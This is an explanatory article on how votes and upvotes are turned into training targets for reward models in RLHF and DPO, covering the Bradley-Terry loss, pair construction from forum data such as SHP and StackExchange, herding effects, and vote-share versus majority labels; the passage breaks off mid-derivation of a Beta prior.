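# How votes on model answers become training targets for reward models

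## What a reward model learns from votes

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single numerical score, which should be higher for answers that people like better. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare some of a model's answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked answers to prompts from a set of 33,000, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model learned from the rankings.

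Developers usually learn what people preferred from votes, such as upvotes on a forum or the choices of several annotators. They then have to decide which scores or ranking the reward model should match, and each option assumes something about how many people voted and how far to trust them.

A reward model saves human time. Training requires a score for everything the model tries, and in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged that getting those scores directly from people would take too much human time. In their experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, which took 3 to 5 seconds on average. A reward model fitted to these picks scored everything else. The experiments with real people needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.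 Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people in some domains found them easier to give than absolute scores, and the comparisons were equally useful for learning what people wanted. Comparisons also avoid the problem that two annotators may mean different things by "7 out of 10".

### From two scores to a probability

Write Δ, the reward gap, for the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that people prefer the first answer with probability

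σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73 percent prefer the first answer, and a gap of 3 means 95 percent. Put differently, Δ is the logarithm of the odds. Chess ratings work the same way: Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, note that a lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to a win rate of 64 percent, which is a Δ of about 0.58.

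Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so the votes don't determine where zero is, and a score of 4 on one prompt is not comparable with a 4 on another. OpenAI shifted its InstructGPT reward model so that answers written by labelers scored 0 on average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy trained from comparisons and warns against reading it as an absolute measurement. Score differences also add up, which means that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C by 6 to 1, even if no one has compared A with C.

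Real voters may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a broader model, in which each answer has a spread of possible scores and the preference probability is the chance that one answer's score exceeds the other's. This gives σ(Δ) if, for example, the difference between the two scores follows a logistic distribution centred on Δ. Christiano and colleagues added a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, whereas under plain Bradley-Terry the chance of a "wrong" vote approaches zero as the gap grows. The plain version is still in use, for example in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), which trains its reward models on preference data that it describes as noisy and often based on the verdicts of other language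 models.

### The loss and its minimum

Let p be the target, the probability that the first answer wins according to the training data. The loss for one pair is the cross-entropy between this target and the model's prediction:

L = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

Since σ(−Δ) equals 1 − σ(Δ), the second term covers the case where the second answer wins. A hard label sets p to 1 or 0, so one term drops out. If the winner is listed first, the remaining term is −log σ(Δ), the form most papers use. A soft label sets p between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues already used the general form. They set p to 1 or 0 for a clear choice and to 0.5 for a tie, and they discarded pairs that the person could not compare.

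To see what the loss does to the scores, differentiate it with respect to Δ. The derivative of log σ(Δ) is 1 − σ(Δ), and the derivative of log σ(−Δ) is −σ(Δ), so

dL/dΔ = −p(1 − σ(Δ)) + (1 − p)σ(Δ) = σ(Δ) − p.

The gradient is the predicted probability minus the target. Training widens the gap while the prediction is below the target and narrows it once the prediction is above. The second derivative, σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), is always positive, so for p strictly between 0 and 1 there is exactly one minimum, where σ(Δ) = p. Solving for the gap gives

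Δ = log(p / (1 − p)).

The loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.41 for a target of 0.6, 2.20 for a target of 0.9, and 4.60 for a target of 0.99. The minimum loss is the entropy of the target, which is 0.67 for p = 0.6. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise equates minimizing this loss with minimizing the divergence between observed and predicted win rates, up to an entropy constant. That constant affects comparisons of raw loss values between runs with hard labels and runs with soft ones.

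With a hard label, the denominator of p / (1 − p) is zero, so the loss approaches its minimum only as the gap between the two scores, Δ, goes to infinity. The gradient, σ(Δ) − 1, shrinks as the gap grows but never changes sign, so every step on that pair pushes the scores further apart. In practice, the scores stay finite, partly because the network shares its weights across all pairs and partly because developers stop training early. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's team made a single pass through the data after finding that longer training could overfit.

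Conflicting votes also keep the gap finite if the developer leaves them in the training data. Suppose ten people judge the same pair and seven choose the first answer. If all ten votes enter training as separate hard labels, their gradients sum to 10σ(Δ) − 7, which is zero at σ(Δ) = 0.7. If the developer instead records only the majority choice as one hard label, the three dissenting votes are lost and the target gap is infinite again. The two methods set different targets, although both label answers "chosen" and "rejected" in the data file.

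### What the votes record

How p should relate to the votes depends on what the voters did, which varies even though preference datasets have a uniform format.

Forum scores are the furthest from a comparison. A comment on Reddit has a score of 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 pairs of comments built from such scores in 18 of the site's communities. Readers vote on each comment separately and may upvote both comments in a pair. A score of 101 can come from 100 upvotes and no downvotes, or from 400 upvotes and 300 downvotes. Scores also reflect things other than quality. Busier communities produce higher scores, early comments get more exposure, and a high score attracts more upvotes because the running score is public. The makers of SHP warn that the labels might have been different if readers had voted independently.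 If one comment has a score of 101 and the other has 9, treating 101 / (101 + 9) as the probability that a reader prefers the first requires an extra assumption.

When several annotators judge the same pair, that assumption is no longer necessary, because the share of votes for an answer directly estimates the probability that an annotator prefers it. If seven out of ten choose one answer, the estimate is 0.7. Repeated votes cost more to collect, and some projects collect only enough to measure agreement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had five different labelers answer 5 percent of the queries. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains on the observed vote fractions, aiming to reproduce them rather than remove the disagreement.

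A cheaper design collects one vote per pair. Askell and colleagues showed users two answers and let them choose one, typically the more helpful and honest, and public chatbot comparison sites collect visitors' choices similarly. Meta gathered over 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. A single vote doesn't show whether another person would agree, and often they wouldn't. The labelers who produced OpenAI's training data for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85 percent for the best labelers on the easiest. If every pair had the same split and people voted independently, an agreement rate of 72.6 percent would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16, and so to a gap of roughly 1.6. Real pairs vary from near unanimity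 to nearly even splits, and single votes don't show which are which.

In a ranking, one person orders several answers at once. OpenAI's labelers ranked 4 to 9 answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The pairs from one ranking are not independent votes, because they all reflect the same person's taste and mistakes. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs into the training data as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

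Graded votes also record how much better the annotator thinks the chosen answer is. Meta's annotators marked the answer they chose as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". On Meta's own helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model picked the annotator's choice in 80.7 percent of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5 percent of the "better" ones, 60.9 percent of the "slightly better" ones and 54.7 percent of the rest, where guessing would give 50. The grades evidently carry information, but they measure the strength of one person's opinion rather than the share of people who hold it. The two seem to be related to some extent, since Meta also found that annotators agreed more often on pairs with more distinct answers, but a grade does not specify a probability.

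### Four answers about sugar

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, reproduce a baking thread from SHP that makes the problem concrete. Someone had baked a cheesecake with about half the sugar, found it delicious, and wondered why recipes call for so much. Four of the answers were:

| Answer | Content | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Explains that sugar balances the richness of the cream cheese, eggs and butter | 101 |
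| B | Always halves the sugar, to taste everything else in the dessert | 15 |
| C | Almost always cuts it by a quarter to a half | 14 |
| D | A pastry chef in Brazil who finds the local recipes too sweet | 9 |

Most readers would probably say that A is well ahead and the other three are about equally good, and Cho and colleagues expect a human evaluator to see it the same way. A hard label sets p = 1 both for A against D, where the votes are 101 to 9, and for B against C, where they are 15 to 14. Both pairs therefore have the same loss and the same infinite target gap between scores. If all scores start out equal, the gradient for each pair starts at −0.5. If the target for B against C were the raw proportion 15/29, its gradient would start at −0.017, about thirty times weaker.

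Suppose the reward model starts by giving all four answers in the thread the same score, and training can move each score freely. With hard labels, each of the six pairs pushes its winner's score up and its loser's score down by half a unit. A wins three pairs, B two, C one and D none, so the net pushes are +1.5 for A, +0.5 for B, −0.5 for C and −1.5 for D. Training therefore begins by spacing the answers evenly, and it would do the same if A's vote score were 16.

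Several methods keep more of the information in the votes than this. Of those in the table below, the margin and the pair weight usually keep the hard label and change other parts of the loss, while the rest replace the label.

| Target | What it keeps of the votes |
| --- | --- |
| Hard label | Which answer won |
| Vote share | The proportion of votes for each answer and, with smoothing, some trace of how many there were |
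| Margin | The winner, plus an extra lead that can grow with the vote gap or the grade |
| Pair weight | The winner, with some pairs counting for more than others |
| Fixed gap | The winner, with a finite lead that the developer sets or scales by the votes |
| Ordered category | The grade of the preference, with no set distance between grades |
| Ranking | The order of all the answers, without counts or distances |

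### Training without a separate reward model

Some experiments with votes skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs and calculates a reward from its probabilities. The reward of an answer is β log(π / π_ref), where π is the answer's probability under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy from before this training, and β is a constant that controls how closely the model must stay to that copy. The full formula has one more term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Δ is therefore still the difference between two rewards, and the loss works with any target p as before. A wider gap now means that the winner has become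 more probable relative to the loser than it was under the frozen copy. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows towards infinity. This is more harmful in DPO because an ever-growing gap overrides the pull towards the frozen copy. Cho and colleagues give this as one reason why DPO often becomes unstable over several passes through the data and needs early stopping. Their own experiments with vote-based targets use DPO and a related method, with GPT-4-Turbo judging the trained models' text. Such experiments test whether a target led to better writing, and only indirectly whether it led to more accurate scores.

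## Building comparison pairs from public upvotes

A forum dump lists comments with their text, posting time and score, but it doesn't pair them for comparison. To train a reward model on them, a developer has to decide which comments to pair, which one in each pair to call the winner, and which pairs to leave out. A comment's score depends on how many people saw it as well as how much they liked it, so the obvious method of picking the higher-scoring comment can be unreliable.

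Suppose n readers see a comment on Reddit, a fraction u of them upvote it and a fraction d downvote it. Since every comment starts at 1, its expected score is

1 + n(u − d).

The data dump gives each comment's score but not n, the number of readers who saw it. Suppose each comment starts with one point. A comment seen by 1,000 readers with a net approval (u − d, the share who upvote minus the share who downvote) of 2 percent scores 21. A comment seen by 200 readers with a net approval of 5 percent scores 11. Sorting by score makes the first comment the winner, although its net approval was lower.

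Developers remove some of the variation in n simply by pairing only comments under the same post, which eliminates differences in traffic between communities and between posts. Within a post, a comment's age and its position on the page still affect n. *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* estimated the effect of position from randomly ordered lists of stories and found that a story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down.

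### The later comment has to win

Stanford's SHP dataset uses timestamps to account for the age of comments, including a pair only if the comment with the higher score was posted later. The later comment has normally had fewer readers, so its higher score must mean higher net approval. If the earlier comment has the higher score, the reason could be quality or just the head start, so SHP excludes the pair.

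The dataset's documentation states this timing rule backwards in one place. Its first numbered criterion accepts "A is preferred to B" when A is "no later than" B, but the explanation further up has A coming after B. The seconds_difference field, which gives the number of seconds by which the preferred comment came after the other one, is also never negative. Anyone who rebuilds the dataset should therefore require the preferred comment to be no earlier than the other one.

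The size of the lead doesn't affect whether this rule keeps a pair. If answer A in the cheesecake thread had been posted first, all three pairs with A would drop out, even though A has 101 points and answer D has 9. If the four answers had been posted in the order D, C, B, A, all six pairs would stay.

The whole route from Reddit to labelled pairs looks like this:

1. Choose the communities. Stanford took 18 with at least 100,000 subscribers, where posts usually ask for something, readers value helpful replies, and the replies have some objective basis. The science questions of askscience qualified, while the personal experiences of AskAmericans did not.
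2. Collect posts. Reddit makes it very hard to get more than the top 1,000 posts of a community, so Stanford searched for the 25 posts most similar to each of those and got up to 7,500 posts per community.
3. Filter the posts. Only unedited text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10 remain, without adult content and without posts by moderators or deleted users.
4. Filter the comments. Stanford collected at most 50 per post and kept those with a score of at least 2, leaving out comments by moderators, deleted users and the author of the post.
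5. Form the pairs by the timing rule.
6. Split the data by post, with 90 percent of posts for training and 5 percent each for validation and testing, so that no post appears in more than one part.

The minimum score of 2 also helps the timing rule by ensuring that both comments have positive net approval. Otherwise, a comment with fewer readers could score higher merely because fewer people had the chance to downvote it.

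The rule still assumes that a later comment has fewer readers, which isn't always true. A late comment that gets a few quick upvotes may rise to the top of the page and end up with more readers than an older comment, as well as more votes. The rule can't detect this because timestamps don't show where on the page a comment appeared.

Some evidence suggests that the rule helps. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) applied it to a Reddit community where users write short stories in response to prompts. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models, all based on the same 1-billion-parameter language model, on pairs from different recipes. Accuracy levelled off at 65 percent with 395,000 pairs that ignored timestamps, and at 70 percent with 1.03 million pairs that followed the timing rule. The full recipe did better than both with only 43,827 pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained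 on those pairs reached 78 percent. The comparison probably overstates the rule's benefit, because Fein and colleagues also used the rule to build the test set, and the two larger training sets differed in their other filters.

The model at 70 percent had a different problem, a strong preference for the longer of two stories. After the pairs were filtered by the timing rule and a minimum difference in upvotes, the longer story won in 65 percent of them, so length was an easy cue to learn. Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer and shorter stories won equally often. More data may also reduce the preference for length. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Very early in training, their model was right on 82 percent of the pairs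 where the longer answer won and 57 percent of those where the shorter one won. The first figure then stayed roughly stable while the second kept rising with the amount of data.

### Leaving out close scores

The timing rule gives a winner for every pair it keeps, however close the scores are. Answers B and C in the cheesecake thread have 15 and 14 points, and two more downvotes on B would reverse their order. Stanford suggests using only pairs whose score ratio is above some threshold, such as 2, and limiting the number of pairs from any one post.

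Leaving timing aside, a minimum ratio of 2 keeps only the three pairs in the cheesecake thread that include A. A's score is 6.7 times B's, 7.2 times C's and 11.2 times D's, while the ratios among B, C and D are all below 1.7. If the reward model starts by scoring all four answers equally, hard labels push its score for A up by 1.5 and each of the other three down by 0.5. Training therefore begins by separating A from the rest, whereas the full set of pairs would have spaced the four answers evenly. The filter removes the pairs for which an infinite target gap made the least sense, but the target gap is still infinite for every remaining pair.

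The limit on pairs per post reduces the risk that a model memorizes comments it sees repeatedly. A post with n comments can produce up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five comments and 1,225 for fifty. With fifty comments, a single comment can appear in 49 pairs. Stanford also recommends only a few passes through the data to reduce memorization.

Stanford tested both restrictions together on the cooking community askculinary, using FLAN-T5-xl, a language model with 3 billion parameters. One version trained only on pairs with a ratio of at least 2 and on no more than five pairs per post. It predicted the winners better than the version trained on everything when the test pairs had a ratio below 3.5, and Stanford saw no real disadvantage above that. The improvement is a little surprising because it includes test pairs with ratios below 2, which were excluded from the smaller training set.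 Close pairs apparently added more noise than useful information. But this was only one community, and because Stanford applied both restrictions at once, we can't tell which one helped.

Stanford used the same restrictions to train SteamSHP-XL, a preference model with 3 billion parameters, on SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The commit history of a smaller version, Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-flan-t5-large* (2023), has entries from February 2023. SteamSHP-XL reached an average accuracy of 72.8 percent, and the smaller model, with about a quarter of the parameters, reached 72.0 percent. According to the model card, *SteamSHP flan t5 xl*, the 72.8 percent covers only the 18,621 of 20,753 test pairs, drawn from both datasets, that were short enough for the model. SHP supplied almost nine tenths of the full test set.

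A single accuracy figure like this depends heavily on how many close pairs the test set contains, so Stanford recommends plotting accuracy against score ratio instead. Accuracy also varies by community. A FLAN-T5-xl model trained on all of SHP gets between 65 and 80 percent on individual communities, and Stanford expects a model trained on one community to predict votes poorly in an unrelated one.

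Wang and colleagues found much less reason to filter. They divided StackExchange pairs into four groups by the difference in votes, trained a model on each group, and tested the models on several benchmarks. These included PPE-Human, which consists of visitors' votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and RewardBench and RM-Bench, which consist of answer pairs where the better answer is known.

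| Difference in votes | PPE-Human | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 63.1 | 79.9 | 75.2 |
| 3–5 | 62.6 | 84.2 | 73.6 |
| 6–10 | 62.3 | 85.5 | 73.2 |
| 11 or more | 62.5 | 85.2 | 71.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the difference in votes has no significant effect. That seems slightly too strong for RewardBench, where the pairs with the closest votes did worst by more than 4 points. But those pairs did best on RM-Bench by almost 2 points, so the results don't support a general preference for wide vote gaps.

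This doesn't contradict Stanford's experiment as directly as it may seem. Vote differences and vote ratios can rank pairs in opposite orders. A pair with 111 and 100 votes falls into the widest group with a ratio of only 1.11, while a pair with 3 and 1 votes falls into the narrowest with a ratio of 3. The tests also measured different things. Stanford checked how well the model predicted further votes in the same community, whereas Wang and colleagues checked how well its preferences carried over to quite different answers. Noise in close pairs may hurt vote prediction but hardly matter for how well preferences carry over.

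### Rounding votes on a logarithmic scale

In 2021, before SHP existed, Askell and colleagues had used another way to remove close pairs. For StackExchange, they replaced the number of upvotes on each answer with

log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest integer,

and added 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. Answers with a negative number of upvotes got −1. They then sampled two answers with distinct scores for each question and skipped the question if there were none. This gave 5.8 million training pairs. Askell and colleagues used them for a first round of preference training before moving on to smaller datasets, and they also tried a version that labels each answer simply as good or bad.

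Without the bonus for acceptance, the formula sorts answers into these groups:

| Upvotes | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2–4 | 2 |
| 5–10 | 3 |
| 11–21 | 4 |
| 22–44 | 5 |
| 45–89 | 6 |
| 90–180 | 7 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the four cheesecake answers, with 101, 15, 14 and 9 points, would score 7, 4, 4 and 3. Only the pair B–C would be dropped, because its scores tie. Subtracting Reddit's extra starting point from each answer gives the same scores. Stanford's minimum ratio of 2 would also remove B–D and C–D, so the logarithmic rule is the milder filter for this thread. Askell and colleagues would then have sampled one of the five remaining pairs. Sampling one pair per question keeps a long thread from dominating the training data, but leaves most of the possible comparisons unused.

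Rounding makes the cut-off uneven. Answers with 11 and 21 upvotes count as tied, although one has nearly twice as many as the other, while answers with 10 and 11 upvotes count as different because a rounding boundary falls between them. A pair is always eligible if 1 + upvotes is at least twice as large for one answer as for the other, since doubling adds exactly 1 to the logarithm. A developer who wants a consistent cut-off could compare the logarithms before rounding and require a minimum difference.

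Under this formula, acceptance adds as much to an answer's score as doubling 1 + upvotes, so on a popular answer it can outweigh dozens of upvotes. If the person who asked about cheesecake had been able to accept C, its score would have risen from 4 to 5, and C would have beaten B. Wang and colleagues instead count acceptance as one additional upvote. Whether the asker deserves more weight than that depends on what the reward model is for. The asker knows whether the answer solved the problem, but other readers may be better judges of whether it is correct.

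Neither group describes a timing rule for StackExchange. Askell and colleagues also made 1.1 million training pairs from Reddit. They chose communities they believed had good data, removed comments from bots, and labelled the comment with more upvotes as the better one. They don't describe a timing rule for these pairs either. In these datasets, an answer or comment can therefore be labelled as the better one because it was posted earlier and had more time to collect votes. Requiring a minimum difference in votes doesn't prevent this, since a large lead may well come from a long head start.

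### Votes that depend on earlier votes

Even after filtering by time and ratio, people's votes may be influenced by the votes they can already see. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested this effect on a news site that resembles Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to three groups. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, one group got an artificial upvote at the moment of posting, another got an artificial downvote, and the third got neither. Random assignment was necessary because a comment with a high score might keep getting upvotes because it is good, not because voters saw its score.

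The artificial upvote made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to upvote the comment, and the final ratings in this group were 25 percent higher on average. Muchnik and colleagues call such effects herding. The artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from users who seemed to be correcting it, and the final ratings did not differ significantly from those of the untreated comments. According to MIT News, upward herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

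Part of this came from attention, because manipulated comments got more votes of both kinds. But in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), one of the experimenters reports little sign that the manipulation drew in different types of voter. The same groups of users gave a different proportion of upvotes, so at least some people changed their opinion. This explanation is more worrying for a reward model, because extra attention inflates n, while a change of opinion alters u and d, so even net approval no longer measures what readers would have thought on their own.

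Herding may work differently on Reddit. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports a similar experiment there, in which one random upvote raised the scores of posts but had no significant effect on comments. One random downvote lowered the average scores of both. SHP consists of comments, so the 25 percent from the other site may overstate upward herding in SHP, and early downvotes may be the larger source of error. But the experiment tested only single votes, so it does not show how a displayed score of 80 affects the next reader.

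Herding matters because most ways of using vote counts treat the votes as independent. As an extreme example, suppose a comment starts with one visible upvote and one visible downvote, and each later reader copies a randomly chosen earlier vote. After 100 such votes, every number of upvotes among them from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so there is about an 11 percent chance of 90 or more, even though no reader had any opinion. If each reader had tossed a coin instead, the number of upvotes would fall between 40 and 60 about 96 percent of the time and would practically never reach 90. Real readers copy much less than this, but any copying makes 100 votes less informative than 100 separate judgments, so a developer who treats scores as binomial counts will be too confident in them.

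A minimum score ratio gives some protection against the effect of a lucky early upvote. If one such vote raises the final score by 25 percent, it can easily explain B's 7 percent lead over C, but is unlikely to explain a ratio of 2. The timing rule doesn't help, because later comments can also get a lucky first vote. Filtering on final scores can't identify the comments that got one, since the dump doesn't contain the order of the votes.

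### Public votes in newer reward models

Some recent projects still use the simplest label, which marks the comment with more upvotes as preferred. *PrefPalette* (2025) applies it to 10,000 pairs of comments from each of about 680 Reddit communities, or 6.8 million pairs in all. Taking the same number from each community avoids an imbalance found in SHP, which has 62,888 pairs from engineering questions and 3,041 from social science questions.

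*KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) labels individual Reddit comments instead of forming pairs. It labels a comment as rewarding if the comment's score is at least 40 percent of the score of the comment it replies to. Dividing by the parent's score is meant to correct for community size, so that a score of 40 under a parent with 100 points counts the same as 4 under a parent with 10. The paper's 1-billion-parameter reward model, trained on about 360,000 examples, predicted this label correctly for 70.8 percent of comments. This figure can't be compared with SteamSHP's accuracy, because *KARMA*'s model judges one comment at a time against a fixed threshold.

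In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts trained one reward model on the conversation alone and another with additional information from Reddit. The second predicted scores better, but language models trained with the first turned out better. This is what one would expect if scores depend partly on how many people see a comment. The community, the time of posting and the author help to predict that number, so a model can use them to predict votes without learning anything about good answers. Accuracy on held-out votes is therefore a poor way to choose between reward models, at least when they have different inputs.

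Scott and Roberts found that training with even the better version consistently made language models less factual, including models that were given no Reddit text, only the scores. Stanford had warned that the preferred comment in SHP is not necessarily the more factual one, and the reward model seems to have passed this weakness on to the language models.

The choice of forum also matters. Wang and colleagues trained separate 7-billion-parameter models on 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Quora and Reddit. The StackExchange model agreed with 62.8 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 60.2 percent for Quora and 55.1 percent for Reddit. On RewardBench, StackExchange scored 84.4, Reddit 77.0 and Quora 69.0. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board did about as well on the Arena votes as the full StackExchange model, so what these models learn is not specific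 to a topic. The pairs were random responses with different net votes, and adding a timing rule might narrow Reddit's gap with StackExchange.

Votes from chatbot comparison sites avoid several of these problems. One visitor sees both answers and chooses between them, so neither answer benefits from being posted earlier or having a visible score. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* uses two public datasets from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and keeps only the non-tied votes on single-turn conversations, which leaves 155,577 pairs. Excluding ties makes every pair fit a hard label, but it leaves the model with no examples where the visitor saw no difference and the target gap is zero.

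Votes on these sites have their own kinds of noise. Arena also supplied 10,000 votes it had flagged as coming from bots or people trying to manipulate the results. Genuine visitors are influenced by length and formatting. When Wang and colleagues corrected for these, their models' measured performance changed substantially on Arena votes but stayed stable on comparisons by trained annotators.

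## Using vote shares as probability targets

Once a developer has chosen the pairs, each one still needs a target. Suppose v1 people voted for the first answer and v2 for the second. There are four common ways to turn these two counts into training data:

- **Majority label.** The pair gets one row with a hard label for the answer with more votes.
- **One row per vote.** Every vote becomes its own row with a hard label, so the same pair appears v1 + v2 times, and the rows may disagree.
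- **Vote share.** The pair gets one row with the soft label v1 / (v1 + v2).
- **Smoothed vote share.** The pair gets one row with the soft label (v1 + c) / (v1 + v2 + 2c), which adds c imaginary votes to each side.

With c = 1, three sets of votes come out like this:

| Treatment | 3:2 | 60:40 | 5:0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One row per vote | 0.6, counted 5 times | 0.6, counted 100 times | 1, counted 5 times |
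| Vote share | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Smoothed vote share | 0.571 | 0.598 | 0.857 |

### One row per vote is a weighted vote share

Write n for the total number of votes and s for the vote share v1 / n. If every vote has its own row, the losses for the pair add up to

−v1 log σ(Δ) − v2 log σ(−Δ) = n × [−s log σ(Δ) − (1 − s) log σ(−Δ)].

The expression in square brackets is the vote-share loss. Both treatments therefore have their minimum at the same reward gap, log(s / (1 − s)), and differ only in the pair weight n. If every pair has five votes, each loss is multiplied by 5, and a lower learning rate cancels this factor.

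The weight matters when the number of votes varies, as it does widely on forums. Cho and colleagues reproduce a thread from SHP in which three comments have 6,018, 21 and 9 points. With one row per vote, the pair formed by the first two comments would count 6,039 times, and the pair formed by the last two would count 30 times.

Weighting each share by its number of votes, n, is statistically correct if the votes are independent and similar pairs all have the same true split. Real pairs are less uniform. Suppose the true split is around 60 to 40 but varies by about 10 percentage points among pairs that the network can't tell apart. Even a perfectly measured share for one pair then only roughly predicts the true split for another. In this case, weighting each share by the inverse of its variance gives 100 votes a little under five times the weight of 5 votes, rather than twenty times.

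Separate rows also take more compute, because the network has to process the same two answers for every vote. Repeating whole pairs could make overfitting worse, as overlapping pairs from one ranking did for InstructGPT.

### Majority labels exaggerate

For a single pair, a majority label has an infinite target gap. But a network trained on many similar pairs can't fit each one separately. The gradient for each pair is σ(Δ) − p, so the gradients cancel when the predicted probability equals the average target. The gap the network learns therefore depends on how often the majority labels favour each side.

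Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to B, and five people vote. A wins the majority if it gets three, four or five votes, which happens with probability 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683. A reward model trained on many such pairs learns that 68 percent of people prefer A, which corresponds to a gap of 0.77 instead of 0.41. More voters make the exaggeration worse:

| Voters per pair | Chance that A wins the majority | Learned gap |
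| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 1.12 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 1.70 |

When votes split almost evenly, majority voting multiplies the reward gap by about 0.8 times the square root of the number of voters. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, proved a general version of this for linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs. With m labelers per example, majority labels inflate the fitted weights by a factor that grows like √m, whereas training on every vote recovers the right scale. A Bradley-Terry model whose scores are linear in some features is a linear classifier, because its reward gap is linear in the difference between the two answers' features.

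Inflating all the reward gaps by about the same factor doesn't change which answer scores higher. But it does matter in reinforcement learning, where developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model, because doubling every gap has the same effect as halving the penalty. And if some pairs have three voters and others have 25, their gaps are no longer on the same scale.

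Cheng and colleagues also found an argument in favour of majority labels. They compared how quickly the two methods find the right direction for the weights, which determines the order of the answers. If the logistic model is correct and each example has m labelers, the variance of the error shrinks like 1/m when training uses every vote, but only like 1/√m when it uses majority labels. If the model is wrong, for example because labelers differ in reliability, more labelers per example no longer improve the estimate from every vote. The majority estimate still improves at its slower rate, because majority labels discard the information that the wrong model would fit incorrectly.

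Real reward models show both sides of this. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley-Terry models on vote shares and on majority labels from datasets with several judgments per pair. They tested them on RewardBench and on PPE-P, the human-preference part of the PPE benchmark. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50 percent gets 0.25. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the base, two of the datasets gave these results:

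| Training data | Label | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | Vote share | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Vote share | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Neither label is consistently more accurate. On PPE-P, though, both majority models have a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than always predicting 50 percent. They pick the winner more often than chance, but their probabilities are far too confident. The vote-share model trained on HelpSteer3 has the same problem to a lesser degree, so vote shares from one group of annotators don't guarantee good probabilities for another. On RewardBench, where few pairs are debatable, large gaps do less harm, and the majority model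 from MultiPref wins on both measures.

Fang and colleagues then used reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a 1-billion-parameter language model, with a larger reward model as the judge. Reward models trained on vote shares and those trained on majority labels did about equally well when they only had to choose the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, the language model trained with majority labels soon got worse. This fits the theory, because choosing the best answer depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their size.

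Text classification gives similar results for accuracy. Kim, Shin and Kang (2023), in *Prefer to Classify*, compared the two kinds of label on six datasets with five annotators per text. Training on soft labels gave higher accuracy on all six, but only by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, and on most datasets the difference was smaller than the spread between training runs.

### Adding imaginary votes

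The plain vote share still has an infinite target gap when the vote is unanimous. With five voters this is common: if 90 percent of people prefer A, all five will choose it in 59 percent of cases. Cho and colleagues solve this with a Bayesian estimate. Before seeing any votes, they assume that the true preference probability θ follows a Beta(c, c) distribution, with density proportional to

θ^(c−1) (1 − θ)^(c−1).

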